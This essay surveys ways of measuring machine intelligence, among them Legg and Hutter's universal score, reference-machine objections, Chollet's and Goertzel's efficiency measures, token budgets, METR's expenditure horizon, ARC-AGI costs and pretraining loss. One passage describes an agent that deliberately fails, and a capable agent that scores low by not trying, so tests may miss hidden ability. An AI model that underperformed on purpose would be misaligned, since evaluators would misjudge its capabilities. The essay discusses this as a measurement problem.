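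Each improvement to the simple program raises its score. It can master the button game if it also remembers its previous action, and it will climb the slide if it plans two turns ahead. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

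### The case for the definition

The formula applies to anything that can receive signals and act, including a fly, a person and a chatbot. An IQ score can't do this, because it shows where someone ranks among other people. A similar ranking of machines would hide the size of the gaps between them, though some could be many orders of magnitude better than others, and a machine's rank could shift every year as the population changed. Legg and Hutter's score doesn't depend on who else takes the test.

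Legg and Hutter's definition also doesn't depend on how the agent works. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, and many people feel such a machine would have no intelligence. Legg and Hutter answer that they don't care, as long as it succeeds in a huge range of situations. They consider consciousness and understanding relevant only where they affect performance.

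Block's machine is a problem for the definition in principle, though nobody will ever build one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an agent could come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by memorising enough of AIXI's opening moves in a table. But if the environment can send just four different signals each turn, the table needs about a trillion entries for the twentieth move alone.

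Another argument for the score is that it measures what engineers want. A machine with a very high score would do well in most simple environments and many complicated ones, so it would be useful whatever we called it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which comes from the study of decisions made with incomplete data, also supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments.

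The measure is meant to cover people, but much of the human brain is specialised for our own senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether we would score much higher than some learning algorithms. In a related experiment by other researchers, people did no better than a simple algorithm called Q-learning. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, suspect that this was because the environments had simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. They may be right, but the abilities we admire in ourselves may also be adapted to one unusual environment.

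### Tests that approximate the score

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because that would require finding the shortest program for each environment. To be sure a program is the shortest, one would have to rule out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell whether those still running will ever finish. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one with no pattern of any kind, although no finite set of tests can check for every pattern.

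Legg and Veness built an approximation called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added a ninth for producing random values. Each program served as an environment, and an agent's AIQ was its average reward. Short programs turn up more often when symbols are chosen at random, so simple environments automatically got more weight. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a turn. They also ran every program a second time with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

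In episodes of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked in the order the researchers had expected. The random agent came last, an agent that only tracked the average reward for each action came second to last, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, came first. In shorter episodes, MC-AIXI fell behind because it was slow to learn. The length of the test can therefore change which agent counts as more intelligent.

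Legg and Veness also varied MC-AIXI's computing resources. The more possible futures it simulated before each move, the higher it scored. When they let it build larger models of its surroundings, the improvement seemed to level off, though the error bars were too wide to be sure. How much extra computation helped MC-AIXI achieve its goals therefore seemed to depend on how the computation was used.

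*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposes a test that adjusts its difficulty to the agent taking it. An examiner can stop the test at any time and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The environments must respond immediately, separate good agents from bad ones, and be balanced so that their scores can be combined fairly. Complex environments count for more than in Legg and Hutter's formula.

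The newest related test uses language models to measure how difficult its questions are. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) asks models to continue sequences such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". A sequence's difficulty is the number of bits needed to describe its rule to a reference language model that has already seen the terms shown, plus the logarithm of the number of steps that model takes to apply the rule. The test's maker can therefore rate a question before any machine has solved it, and can write certified questions that are roughly 190 bits harder than the strongest model tested can solve.

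The twelve models tested succeeded less often as the calculated difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79, and their abilities correlated at 0.76 with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second correlation is encouraging for a score built on theory, since the index comes from entirely different tests. But twelve models is a small sample, and continuing a sequence is only part of achieving goals. Legg and Veness made the second criticism of an earlier version of the test, in which the questions also didn't respond to the agent's actions, so the agent never had to explore.

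### The choice of reference machine

An environment's complexity depends on the language the programs are written in. Suppose the reference machine in the example above has a one-symbol command for chess. Chess now needs 1 bit and has a weight of 1/2, while the button game needs 4 bits (weight 1/16) and the slide needs 5 (weight 1/32). With the same rewards as before, the specialist scores 0.51 and the generalist 0.09, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

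Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translation program, so switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of that program, to every complexity. But the weights are powers of two, so a translator of only 10 bits could change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

For any environment, Hibbard constructs a reference machine that produces it from a one-bit program and requires every other program to begin with a long string of zeros. That environment then has a weight of 1/2, and the string can be made long enough that all the others together weigh less than any chosen positive amount. The resulting "universal" score depends almost entirely on performance in one environment.

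Leike and Hutter go further, with Hutter criticising his own measure. They describe an environment in which one first move brings no reward forever and any other brings full reward forever. Suppose this environment has 99.9% of the weight, and AIXI, designed for a different reference machine, opens with the unrewarded move. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while an agent that opens with any other move scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any strategy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which that strategy gets almost the highest possible score. They conclude that the measure is subjective.

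Defenders reply that these machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter expected that switching from one simple reference machine to another would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. The AIQ experiments offer some support for this. Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on BF's tape and the order of its outputs and got much the same results, but they tried only minor variations on one machine. The physicist Markus Müller tried to identify the most natural machine mathematically and failed. Leike and Hutter considered requiring that a reference machine have a short translation program to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

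It seems better to admit that the choice is a judgement about which environments matter. Hibbard suggests writing the environments in an ordinary numerical programming language, because people describe the physical world mostly in numbers. He also suggests setting a minimum program length so that a few tiny programs can't dominate the score. Hernández-Orallo uses language models as his reference machines, which builds in human culture. Both suggestions make the score more relevant to our world but less universal.

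*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the related objection that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, although almost all environments are more complex. The cut-off varies with the reference machine, but Hibbard points out that a finite list of environments can always determine the score to any desired accuracy. He adds that the environment programs work like exam questions, and since longer ones tend to be harder, perhaps they should count for more. With infinitely many environments, though, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero. The bias towards short programs can also be milder in practice. Legg and Veness found that a good share of their random BF programs were at least 20 symbols long, because long programs are individually unlikely but very numerous.

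### Goals, rewards and willingness

Rewards are a crude substitute for goals. Real agents often have their own aims, and they don't receive points from the world around them. Legg and Hutter accept that a reward is an interpretation of what has happened, as pain is when someone touches a hot stove. They considered making the reward part of the agent, but a perfect agent could then give itself the maximum all the time, much as people take drugs. A separate system that observes the environment and assigns the rewards would be more accurate. They leave it out for simplicity, which seems reasonable because the formula would work in much the same way with it included.

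An agent also has to find out what the task is while trying to do it. A low score can mean that the agent couldn't solve the puzzle, or that it never discovered there was one. With people and language models, a tester can lessen this problem by including written instructions in the first observation.

An agent's unwillingness to try is harder to deal with. A bright child who is bored by an intelligence test may leave it blank, and the formula would give the child a low score. Legg and Hutter say that if an agent has no goal, or no wish to pursue one, its intelligence is unobservable and makes no practical difference. That may be fine for a machine that never does anything, but it's less satisfactory for a child or machine that might become interested later.

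An agent could also fail on purpose. Leike and Hutter describe AIXI's "twin sister", which tries to get as little reward as possible. It needs to understand its environments just as well as AIXI does, yet it gets the lowest possible score. A test like AIQ would reveal this, because random behaviour scores zero and the twin would score far below that. The test would not detect a clever agent that ignored rewards. Because AIQ also runs every program with its rewards reversed, that agent's gains and losses would cancel, and it would score zero. A high score is therefore good evidence of ability, but a low score can also come from a capable agent that isn't trying to earn rewards.

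### Intelligence and power

If someone gave you a billion dollars, you could achieve many more of your goals, but you wouldn't be any more intelligent. This seems at first to be a counterexample to Legg and Hutter's informal definition. A billion dollars would have helped almost anyone, in almost any job or country, at any time in the past century, which is surely a wide range of environments. It would have helped more often than knowing the birthdays of American presidents, which people tend to count towards intelligence.

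The formula avoids the problem because the agent in it is only a rule for choosing actions. The agent's bank balance and body belong to the environment, so being rich or strong doesn't make it more intelligent.

Testing people in many environments removes the effect of wealth only if the environments determine how much wealth each person starts with. Suppose Ann has a billion dollars and ordinary judgement, while Ben has a hundred dollars and excellent judgement. In the actual world, Ann achieves 80% of her goals this year and Ben achieves 40%. Now suppose they both face the same four situations, two that start with a billion dollars and two that start with a hundred. Ann achieves 80% of her goals in each rich situation and 20% in each poor one, averaging 50%. Ben achieves 90% and 40%, averaging 65%. Ben does better here because they both start with the same wealth in each situation. If Ann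 could take her own fortune into all four, she would again achieve more of her goals than Ben.

Luck can also distort a result from a single environment. In a game that Legg and Hutter describe, a stranger points to twenty $10 notes, one after another, and each time asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player is saying yes, but the stranger has planned all along to shoot anyone who says yes to that one, and does. A player too dim to have noticed the pattern might say no and live, and so do better in this game, even though the sensible player will do better over many different games.

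Agent and environment are harder to separate in people than in programs. Charm, for example, depends partly on knowing what to say and partly on having a pleasant face. The formula assigns the knowledge to the agent and the face to the environment, which is logical enough, but the two would be hard to measure separately.

"Practical goal-achievement" can mean how many goals a system achieves in the world with the money, tools and access it has, or how well it would do from a standard starting position in many different situations. Someone who wants to know how much AI will change the economy needs the first measure, while someone who wants to know whether machines are getting smarter needs the second. If a company gives the same model a larger budget and permission to sign contracts, the model will achieve more in the first sense without having improved in the second. A graph of what AI accomplishes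 in the world will therefore rise partly because people are trusting it with more money, tools and access. To use such a graph as evidence about intelligence, one would have to hold those resources fixed.

### Counting success in bits

People who agree to measure intelligence by goals achieved still have to choose a unit. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes one that is very different from Legg and Hutter's reward. Yudkowsky ranks the possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, counts those at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and divides by the total number of possible outcomes. The agent's optimization power in bits is the base-two logarithm of one over this fraction, so a smaller fraction means more optimization power.

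A result among the best one in 1,024 outcomes counts as 10 bits, because 1,024 is ten twos multiplied together. In a smaller example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an agent achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved, which is one in four, or 2 bits. The method uses only the order of the outcomes, so the score is the same whether the best outcome is slightly better than the second best or a thousand times better.

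Yudkowsky's measure also needs somebody to decide which outcomes count as possible and how likely each would be if nobody were trying. Opening a lock with a four-digit code means hitting one combination in 10,000, which is 13.3 bits. A six-digit lock takes 19.9 bits. A person with the right key card opens either lock in a second and gets credit for all the bits, though the six-digit lock was no harder for them. The score depends heavily on how many outcomes are counted as possible. This is similar to the problem with the reference machine, where the score also depends on somebody's choice.

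The key card is also an example of power without intelligence. A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't equate intelligence with the raw number of bits in any one domain. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". This definition again requires a wide range of environments, and it also takes into account the resources used.

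The same progress looks very different in the two units. Suppose a machine improves at some task so that each year only half as many of the possible outcomes are at least as good as the one it achieves, and the environment gives a reward equal to the share of outcomes the machine has beaten.

| Year | Result is among the best | Optimization power | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one in 2 | 1 bit | 0.5 |
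| 2 | one in 4 | 2 bits | 0.75 |
| 3 | one in 8 | 3 bits | 0.875 |
| 4 | one in 16 | 4 bits | 0.9375 |
| 10 | one in 1,024 | 10 bits | 0.999 |

Optimization power grows linearly, by one bit a year. The number after "one in" grows exponentially, doubling every year. The reward rises quickly and then flattens, because each year's gain is half the previous one. Someone could use this table to argue that progress is steady, explosive, or nearly stopped.

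Legg and Hutter's score must eventually flatten out because it can't exceed 1, or even reach it, since some environments give no reward whatever the agent does. If a machine scores 0.5 today, no successor can double its score. An intelligence explosion measured this way would look like a curve levelling off just below a ceiling. That shape results from how they set up the rewards and isn't evidence that explosions can't happen. Optimization power also has a ceiling in any one problem with a finite number of outcomes, but larger problems have higher ceilings, and problems can be arbitrarily large.

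Neither score depends on how much effort the agent put in. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that his formula leaves out the number of attempts. A machine that finds a one-in-1,024 outcome on its first try gets 10 bits, and so does a machine that tries outcomes at random until it finds one as good, which would take about a thousand tries.

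## Achievement per unit of resource

Legg and Hutter's formula ignores how much computation a program uses, so two programs that choose the same action in every situation get equal scores, even if one needs a million times as much computation as the other. Legg and Hutter defend this result. Some of the definitions of intelligence they had collected mention limited resources, an addition they consider "either superfluous, or wrong".

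They argue that if computing power is unavoidably limited, every agent faces the limit, so a definition needn't mention it. If it isn't limited, and somebody discovers a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person, which nobody would call more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

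The rat example is convincing, but the first argument doesn't fit their formula well, because the formula's environments don't change while the agent thinks. If the efficient program takes one second per move, the other takes eleven and a half days, so it would fail at tasks with deadlines. A defender of the definition could add environments that keep changing while the agent thinks. The two programs' scores would then differ, even though the definition still wouldn't mention resources. The same approach works for money if the agent has to buy its electricity with its rewards, but then somebody has to set the price.

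Legg and Hutter also say that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. That is true of brain tissue and calories, but less true of time and teaching. A pupil seems cleverer if she solves in ten minutes what takes her classmate three hours, or if she needs one lesson instead of twenty. The formula does favour quick learners, because an agent that learns from little data starts collecting rewards sooner. Legg and Hutter call computational efficiency a key goal of AI research, but they keep it separate from intelligence.

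### Definitions that count resources

Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, puts resources into the definition itself. His "efficient pragmatic general intelligence" is:

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(T) × (η(Q) ÷ Q) × V(π, μ, g, T)

The sum runs over every environment μ, goal g, period of time T and amount of resources Q. V is how far agent π can expect to achieve the goal. Whoever uses the formula can choose the weights ν for environments and γ for goals. τ is 1 if the period is a sensible length for judging that goal and 0 otherwise. η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses Q units of resources, where Q combines time, memory and energy into one number.

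The formula therefore divides achievement by resources in each case and adds up the results. The wasteful program scores a millionth of what the efficient one does. However, dividing case by case can give a higher score to an agent that uses more resources on average. Suppose two agents both achieve 0.8 of a goal. One always uses 2 units of resources and scores 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.4. The other uses 1 unit half the time and 100 units the other half, and scores 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.005) = 0.404, which is slightly higher, although it uses about 25 times as much on average.

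In 1995, the AI researcher Pei Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". This makes scarcity a condition for intelligence rather than a quantity to divide achievement by, so AIXI, with its unlimited computing power, wouldn't qualify. Legg and Hutter quote four definitions that mention efficiency and suggest that three may be merely superfluous, which seems to imply that they consider Wang's wrong. His definition also gives no number, so intelligence as he defines it can't be plotted on a graph.

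Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, counts different resources, namely what a system knew at the start and what it had to be shown. For each task, his formula takes:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The measure then averages over the ways training could go and over a chosen set of tasks, weighting each task by how much we value it. Priors are the share of the task's shortest solution that the system contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training, measured on the same scale, so information it already has doesn't count. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system can't get from its starting knowledge and the simplest program that fits the training examples.

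Suppose two learners both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. If one needs 0.2 of experience and the other 0.5, they score 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1. A third system that has the whole solution built in scores zero, because the task has no generalisation difficulty for it. Chollet would therefore give a score of zero to Block's gigantic table of replies, which Legg and Hutter were willing to call intelligent.

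Chollet agrees with Legg and Hutter, however, about the two programs that act identically. His formula leaves out computation, time and energy, so the programs score the same if they also learn identically. He lists efficiency in these resources as a possible addition, along with the risk a learner runs while gaining experience, and says he left them out because information seemed the most useful resource for AI researchers to focus on.

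*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's theory, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. In Chollet's terms, a doctor who learned slowly and now makes brilliant diagnoses has much skill but little intelligence, though most of her patients would call her intelligent.

### Thermostats and mathematicians

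A thermostat can score higher than a mathematician on goals achieved per watt. Suppose both have the same 1,000 goals for the day, including keeping a room at 20°C. The thermostat achieves only that one and uses a thousandth of a watt. The mathematician achieves 900, and her brain uses about 20 watts. The thermostat therefore achieves 1,000 goals per watt, and the mathematician achieves 45.

Achievement per unit of resource is not a fair way to compare systems, because achievements don't add up the way amounts of flour do. Price per kilogram works for flour because two bags contain twice as much as one. But twenty thousand thermostats use as much power as one mathematician, and together they still can't prove a theorem.

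A ratio also favours systems that stop early. If $1 of computing solves 40% of a set of problems, $10 solves 60% and $100 solves 75%, then success per dollar falls from 40 percentage points to 6 to 0.75, and a system that stops after the first dollar is rated the most efficient.

Goertzel mentions a way round this, which is to treat low use of time, memory and energy as further goals to balance against the rest, without dividing by them. Chollet compares systems only at a fixed level of skill that all of them can reach, so a thermostat never enters a contest in mathematics. A curve of performance against budget preserves the information that both approaches need. Here are two invented systems:

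| Budget per task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | 20% |
| $10 | 55% | 40% |
| $100 | 60% | 60% |
| $1,000 | 65% | 80% |

The curves cross at $100. Someone with $10 to spend on each task should prefer A, and someone with $1,000 should prefer B. One can also compare the cost of reaching a given score. If the scores rise smoothly between the rows, 55% costs $10 with A and about $56 with B, but 65% costs $1,000 with A and about $180 with B. Which system is more efficient depends on the budget or the target score. The two programs that act identically would have curves of the same shape, but the wasteful program's curve would be shifted to the right by a factor of a million.

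A whole curve is awkward to quote, but METR (2026) describes ways to reduce one to a single number. One is the payment that would leave a user as well off as having the system. Suppose each percentage point is worth $10 to her. She would do best to spend about $22 with A, and net of that spending A is worth about $545, compared with about $500 for B. If each point is worth $100, A is worth about $5,950 and B about $7,010. The number therefore depends on what she wants the system for.

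### Budgets counted in tokens

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured curves of this kind in 2026. It counted budgets in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved results on two software benchmarks by about 25%. The gain was about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where the maximum budget was five million tokens.

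The full paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), covers seven benchmarks. For five of them, it compares the largest budget tested with the budgets that other testers usually allow:

| Benchmark | Usual maximum, in tokens | AISI's maximum | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
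| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Most of the 25% gain on software therefore lies within the larger budgets that some testers already allow. Testing at the usual budgets misses more in mathematics, but AISI used only 12 FrontierMath problems, and the average gain has a spread of plus or minus 11 points. The other two benchmarks test hacking. Models solved about 8% of AISI's short hacking tasks only after the budget reached ten million tokens.

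The scoring is generous. A model could submit up to 999 answers to a task, and a run counted as a success once any answer was correct, even if the model wasn't told which one. A curve drawn this way can never fall. Counting only the first or last answer lowered success rates on most benchmarks, but the effect of larger budgets looked much the same.

AISI also compared the tokens an agent needs with the time a skilled person needs, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks. For the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, the relationship was a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs between 5 and 10 times as many tokens. AISI's own illustration rises more steeply, from thousands of tokens for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. The data exclude tasks that no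 agent solved, so the law may not hold for harder work.

Because long tasks need more tokens, a fixed token budget cuts them off first. One simulated attack on a computer network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI estimated time horizons for hacking tasks at an 80% success rate. At the current frontier, a budget of 2.5 million tokens gives a horizon of roughly 2 hours, and 50 million tokens gives 14. Across the past year's models, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, so the choice of budget changes the apparent speed of progress.

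If the horizon doubled every 5 months with the small budget, a trend 60% steeper would double it about every 3 months. After 15 months, the horizon would have grown 8-fold on the first trend and about 28-fold on the second, even though both trends describe the same models.

Newer models improved mainly by solving tasks that older ones couldn't and by succeeding more consistently. They also used fewer tokens per solved task on the software and hacking benchmarks, but not clearly fewer on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Someone who measured intelligence by tokens per correct answer could conclude from those two tests that little had changed.

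The philosopher Toby Ord points out that if costs grow faster than time horizons, part of the apparent progress comes from higher spending. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, finds little sign of this. It estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have become many times longer.

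### The expenditure horizon

METR (2026) measures resources in money so that it can compare AI agents with people, who don't consume tokens. It defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and human experts would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the experts on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight specified chips. Contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had a language model estimate the work behind every entry. From the interviews and the model's output, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours to gain each further 1% in speed, which costs roughly $2,500.

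Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, each with up to $10,000 for running costs and experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that survived a retest, so their horizon is $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 improved on the record the most, by about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 improved on it by about 1%. The contest's maintainer judged that only around 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's was worth keeping, and called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs".

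The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If a 1% gain costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 and GPT-5.5 overtakes it with $160. If the same gain costs people $10,000, Opus 4.8 leads again, with $14,400 to GPT-5.5's $9,400. A tenfold change in the assumed cost of human work changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, even though the model's performance is the same.

An expenditure horizon exists only if people overtake the agent as the budget grows. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that this is currently the usual pattern, because agents solve many problems cheaply and then stop making progress. He thinks there are few tasks that an agent can do only at a higher cost than a person. In the speedrun, Opus 4.8 spent up to $10,000 on a gain that would have cost about $3,750 in human work. This looks like an exception, but METR gave its agents constant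 access to 32 expensive chips, and experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs.

If agents become better value at every budget, the curves will no longer cross and the horizon will be infinite. Suppose a budget of b dollars buys b^0.5 units of improvement from people, and 2 × b^k units from an agent whose exponent k rises by 0.1 a year:

| Year | Exponent k | Agent's improvement for $10,000 | Expenditure horizon |
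|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 5 | $6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 13 | $10 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 32 | $32 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 80 | $1,024 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 200 | infinite |

The exponent grows linearly, so the improvement that $10,000 buys grows exponentially, by a factor of 2.5 a year. The horizon grows ever faster and becomes infinite in year 5, when the agent is twice as good as people at every budget. A graph of expenditure horizons could therefore reach infinity at a finite date without an intelligence explosion.

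### ARC-AGI and the price of a game

Chollet's 2019 paper came with a set of puzzles meant to test intelligence as he defined it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, which runs the later versions, publishes the cost of a run beside its score. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots the two against each other, on the grounds that true intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources".

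*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 24%, at $0.20 per task. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. It had also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, in which players must work out the rules and aims of unfamiliar games without instructions. The best ARC-AGI-3 score that July was about 30%.

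ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives costs for an earlier model in the series, from September. In the standard setup, the model could carry forward only the notes it had chosen to write. It scored 62.7% for $26,098 at its highest reasoning effort and 35.2% for $49,791 with reasoning effort switched off. Scores can therefore fall as spending rises, a pattern that AISI's scoring method rules out. The highest setting may have cost less because thinking harder about each move avoided useless ones.

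When ARC Prize let the same model keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the next, its score at the highest setting rose to 98.6% and the cost fell to $17,332. A model's measured efficiency therefore depends partly on the software around it. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts that companies may use different settings if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize also counts the moves a player makes, which is close to Chollet's idea of experience. With its hidden reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines by this measure. But moves are only part of the denominator in Chollet's formula, which also includes prior knowledge. The model had learned from an enormous amount of text before its first game, and nobody has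 measured how much of that counts as relevant prior knowledge.

The comparison in money depends on what counts as a person's cost. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. At that rate, the $17,332 spent on GPT-6 Astra would have paid for about 1,350 attempts. ARC Prize also calculates that the electricity to power a human brain during a game would cost 0.067 cents, so the same money would power a brain for about 26 million games. Neither comparison is quite fair, since the model's price includes chips, buildings and profit, while the brain's electricity cost leaves out the twenty years it takes to raise and educate a person.

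## Prediction error as a measure of intelligence

To measure a language model's prediction error, a tester takes text the model has never seen, reveals it one token at a time, and records the probability the model gave each token before it appeared. The result does not depend on whose prices one uses, as a cost does, or on who wrote the test, as a test score does.

People take good prediction as a sign of intelligence because it is hard to predict something well without understanding it. A model that reliably predicts what follows "3,719 × 4,283 =" must be able to multiply, since there are too many such sums to memorise. A model that predicts how a programmer repaired a faulty line of code has probably found the fault. But a model can also lower its error by learning less impressive things, such as how often a company's programmers leave a blank line, and it has to predict a mediocre chess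 player's blunders to predict that player's moves.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it well. A compression program gives short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. With an ideal code, a token with a probability of 1/2 takes up 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes up 10, so a better predictor produces a smaller file. The Kolmogorov complexity in Legg and Hutter's formula is the extreme case, because the shortest program that produces a text is its most compressed version. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a single compressor on a very large body of data.

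Prediction error falls between the resources that go into a model and the goals the model achieves. It measures a result, so a company can't improve it by running its chips for longer on something useless. But low prediction error isn't useful in itself, because nobody needs to guess the contents of a file that already exists. Similarly, a runner's resting heart rate usually falls as she gets fitter, but she doesn't race to lower it.

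### From probabilities to a loss

Suppose a model is given the beginning of a story, and the next four tokens are "the", "old", "dog" and "barked". The probabilities here are invented.

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Loss | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| old | 0.1 | 2.303 | 3.32 |
| dog | 0.25 | 1.386 | 2.00 |
| barked | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.32 |

The loss on each token is the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so a lower probability means a higher loss. The four losses add up to 4.605 and average 1.15. This average is the model's loss on the passage, which researchers also call cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. The perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2, so the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1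 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. A model's pretraining loss is the same average over a much larger body of unseen text, measured before any later stage of training.

OpenAI's loss figures fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a model it was using this year. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. One could therefore describe the same improvement as a 23% fall in loss, a rise of ten percentage points in the typical probability of the correct token, or a roughly 10¹⁰⁰-fold rise in the probability of a 1,000-token file.

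### Pachocki's case

Pachocki argues mainly from history. GPT-2 was arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples. GPT-3.5, with a loss of 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, with a loss of 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, which researchers then developed into today's reasoning models. Models with losses below 0.8 had new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which began to produce groundbreaking results. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

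No single benchmark covers this whole period, since models had largely mastered the tests of GPT-2's day by the time of GPT-4. Loss scores every model on the same text and can reflect abilities that nobody has thought to test. Pachocki therefore suggests loss as a shared benchmark for general intelligence. He also proposes that companies agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better.

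But people matched the losses to the abilities only afterwards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki agrees that this wasn't clear in advance, and he doesn't know what will appear at a loss of 0.70. Mowshowitz adds that almost everything about these models improves over time, so the lower loss may not have caused the leap in mathematics.

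Pachocki concedes four limits to this measure. Companies train on different mixtures of data and test on different text, so their losses are hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It leaves out improvements made after pretraining, including reasoning in steps, which makes a model far more capable without lowering its loss. Nobody knows how low the loss can go, because no real text is completely predictable.

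Loss is a poor guide to performance on particular tasks, partly because it is averaged over all tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token solution to a mathematical problem contains one crucial step. If a model raises the probability of that step from 0.001 to 0.5, its average loss falls by 0.006. If another model raises the probability of 900 easy tokens from 0.95 to 0.96, its average loss falls by 0.009. The second model's loss falls more, even though the first model is much more likely to solve the problem.

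### Comparing one company's loss with another's

Microsoft soon published a loss of 0.819 for its model MAI-2 Base, which it had tested on OpenAI's text with OpenAI's permission. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Mustafa Suleyman says this is close to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, the model as it stood after pretraining. The two losses are comparable because both companies used the same text and the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

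Other companies use different tokenizers, so Suleyman suggests they may need to report bits per byte instead. Suppose two models each compress a 1,000-byte file to 360 bits. If the first model's tokenizer splits the file into 250 tokens and the second's splits it into 200, their losses are 1.00 and 1.25 nats per token. The second model looks much worse only because each of its tokens covers more text. Dividing the 360 bits by 1,000 bytes gives both models 0.36 bits per byte.

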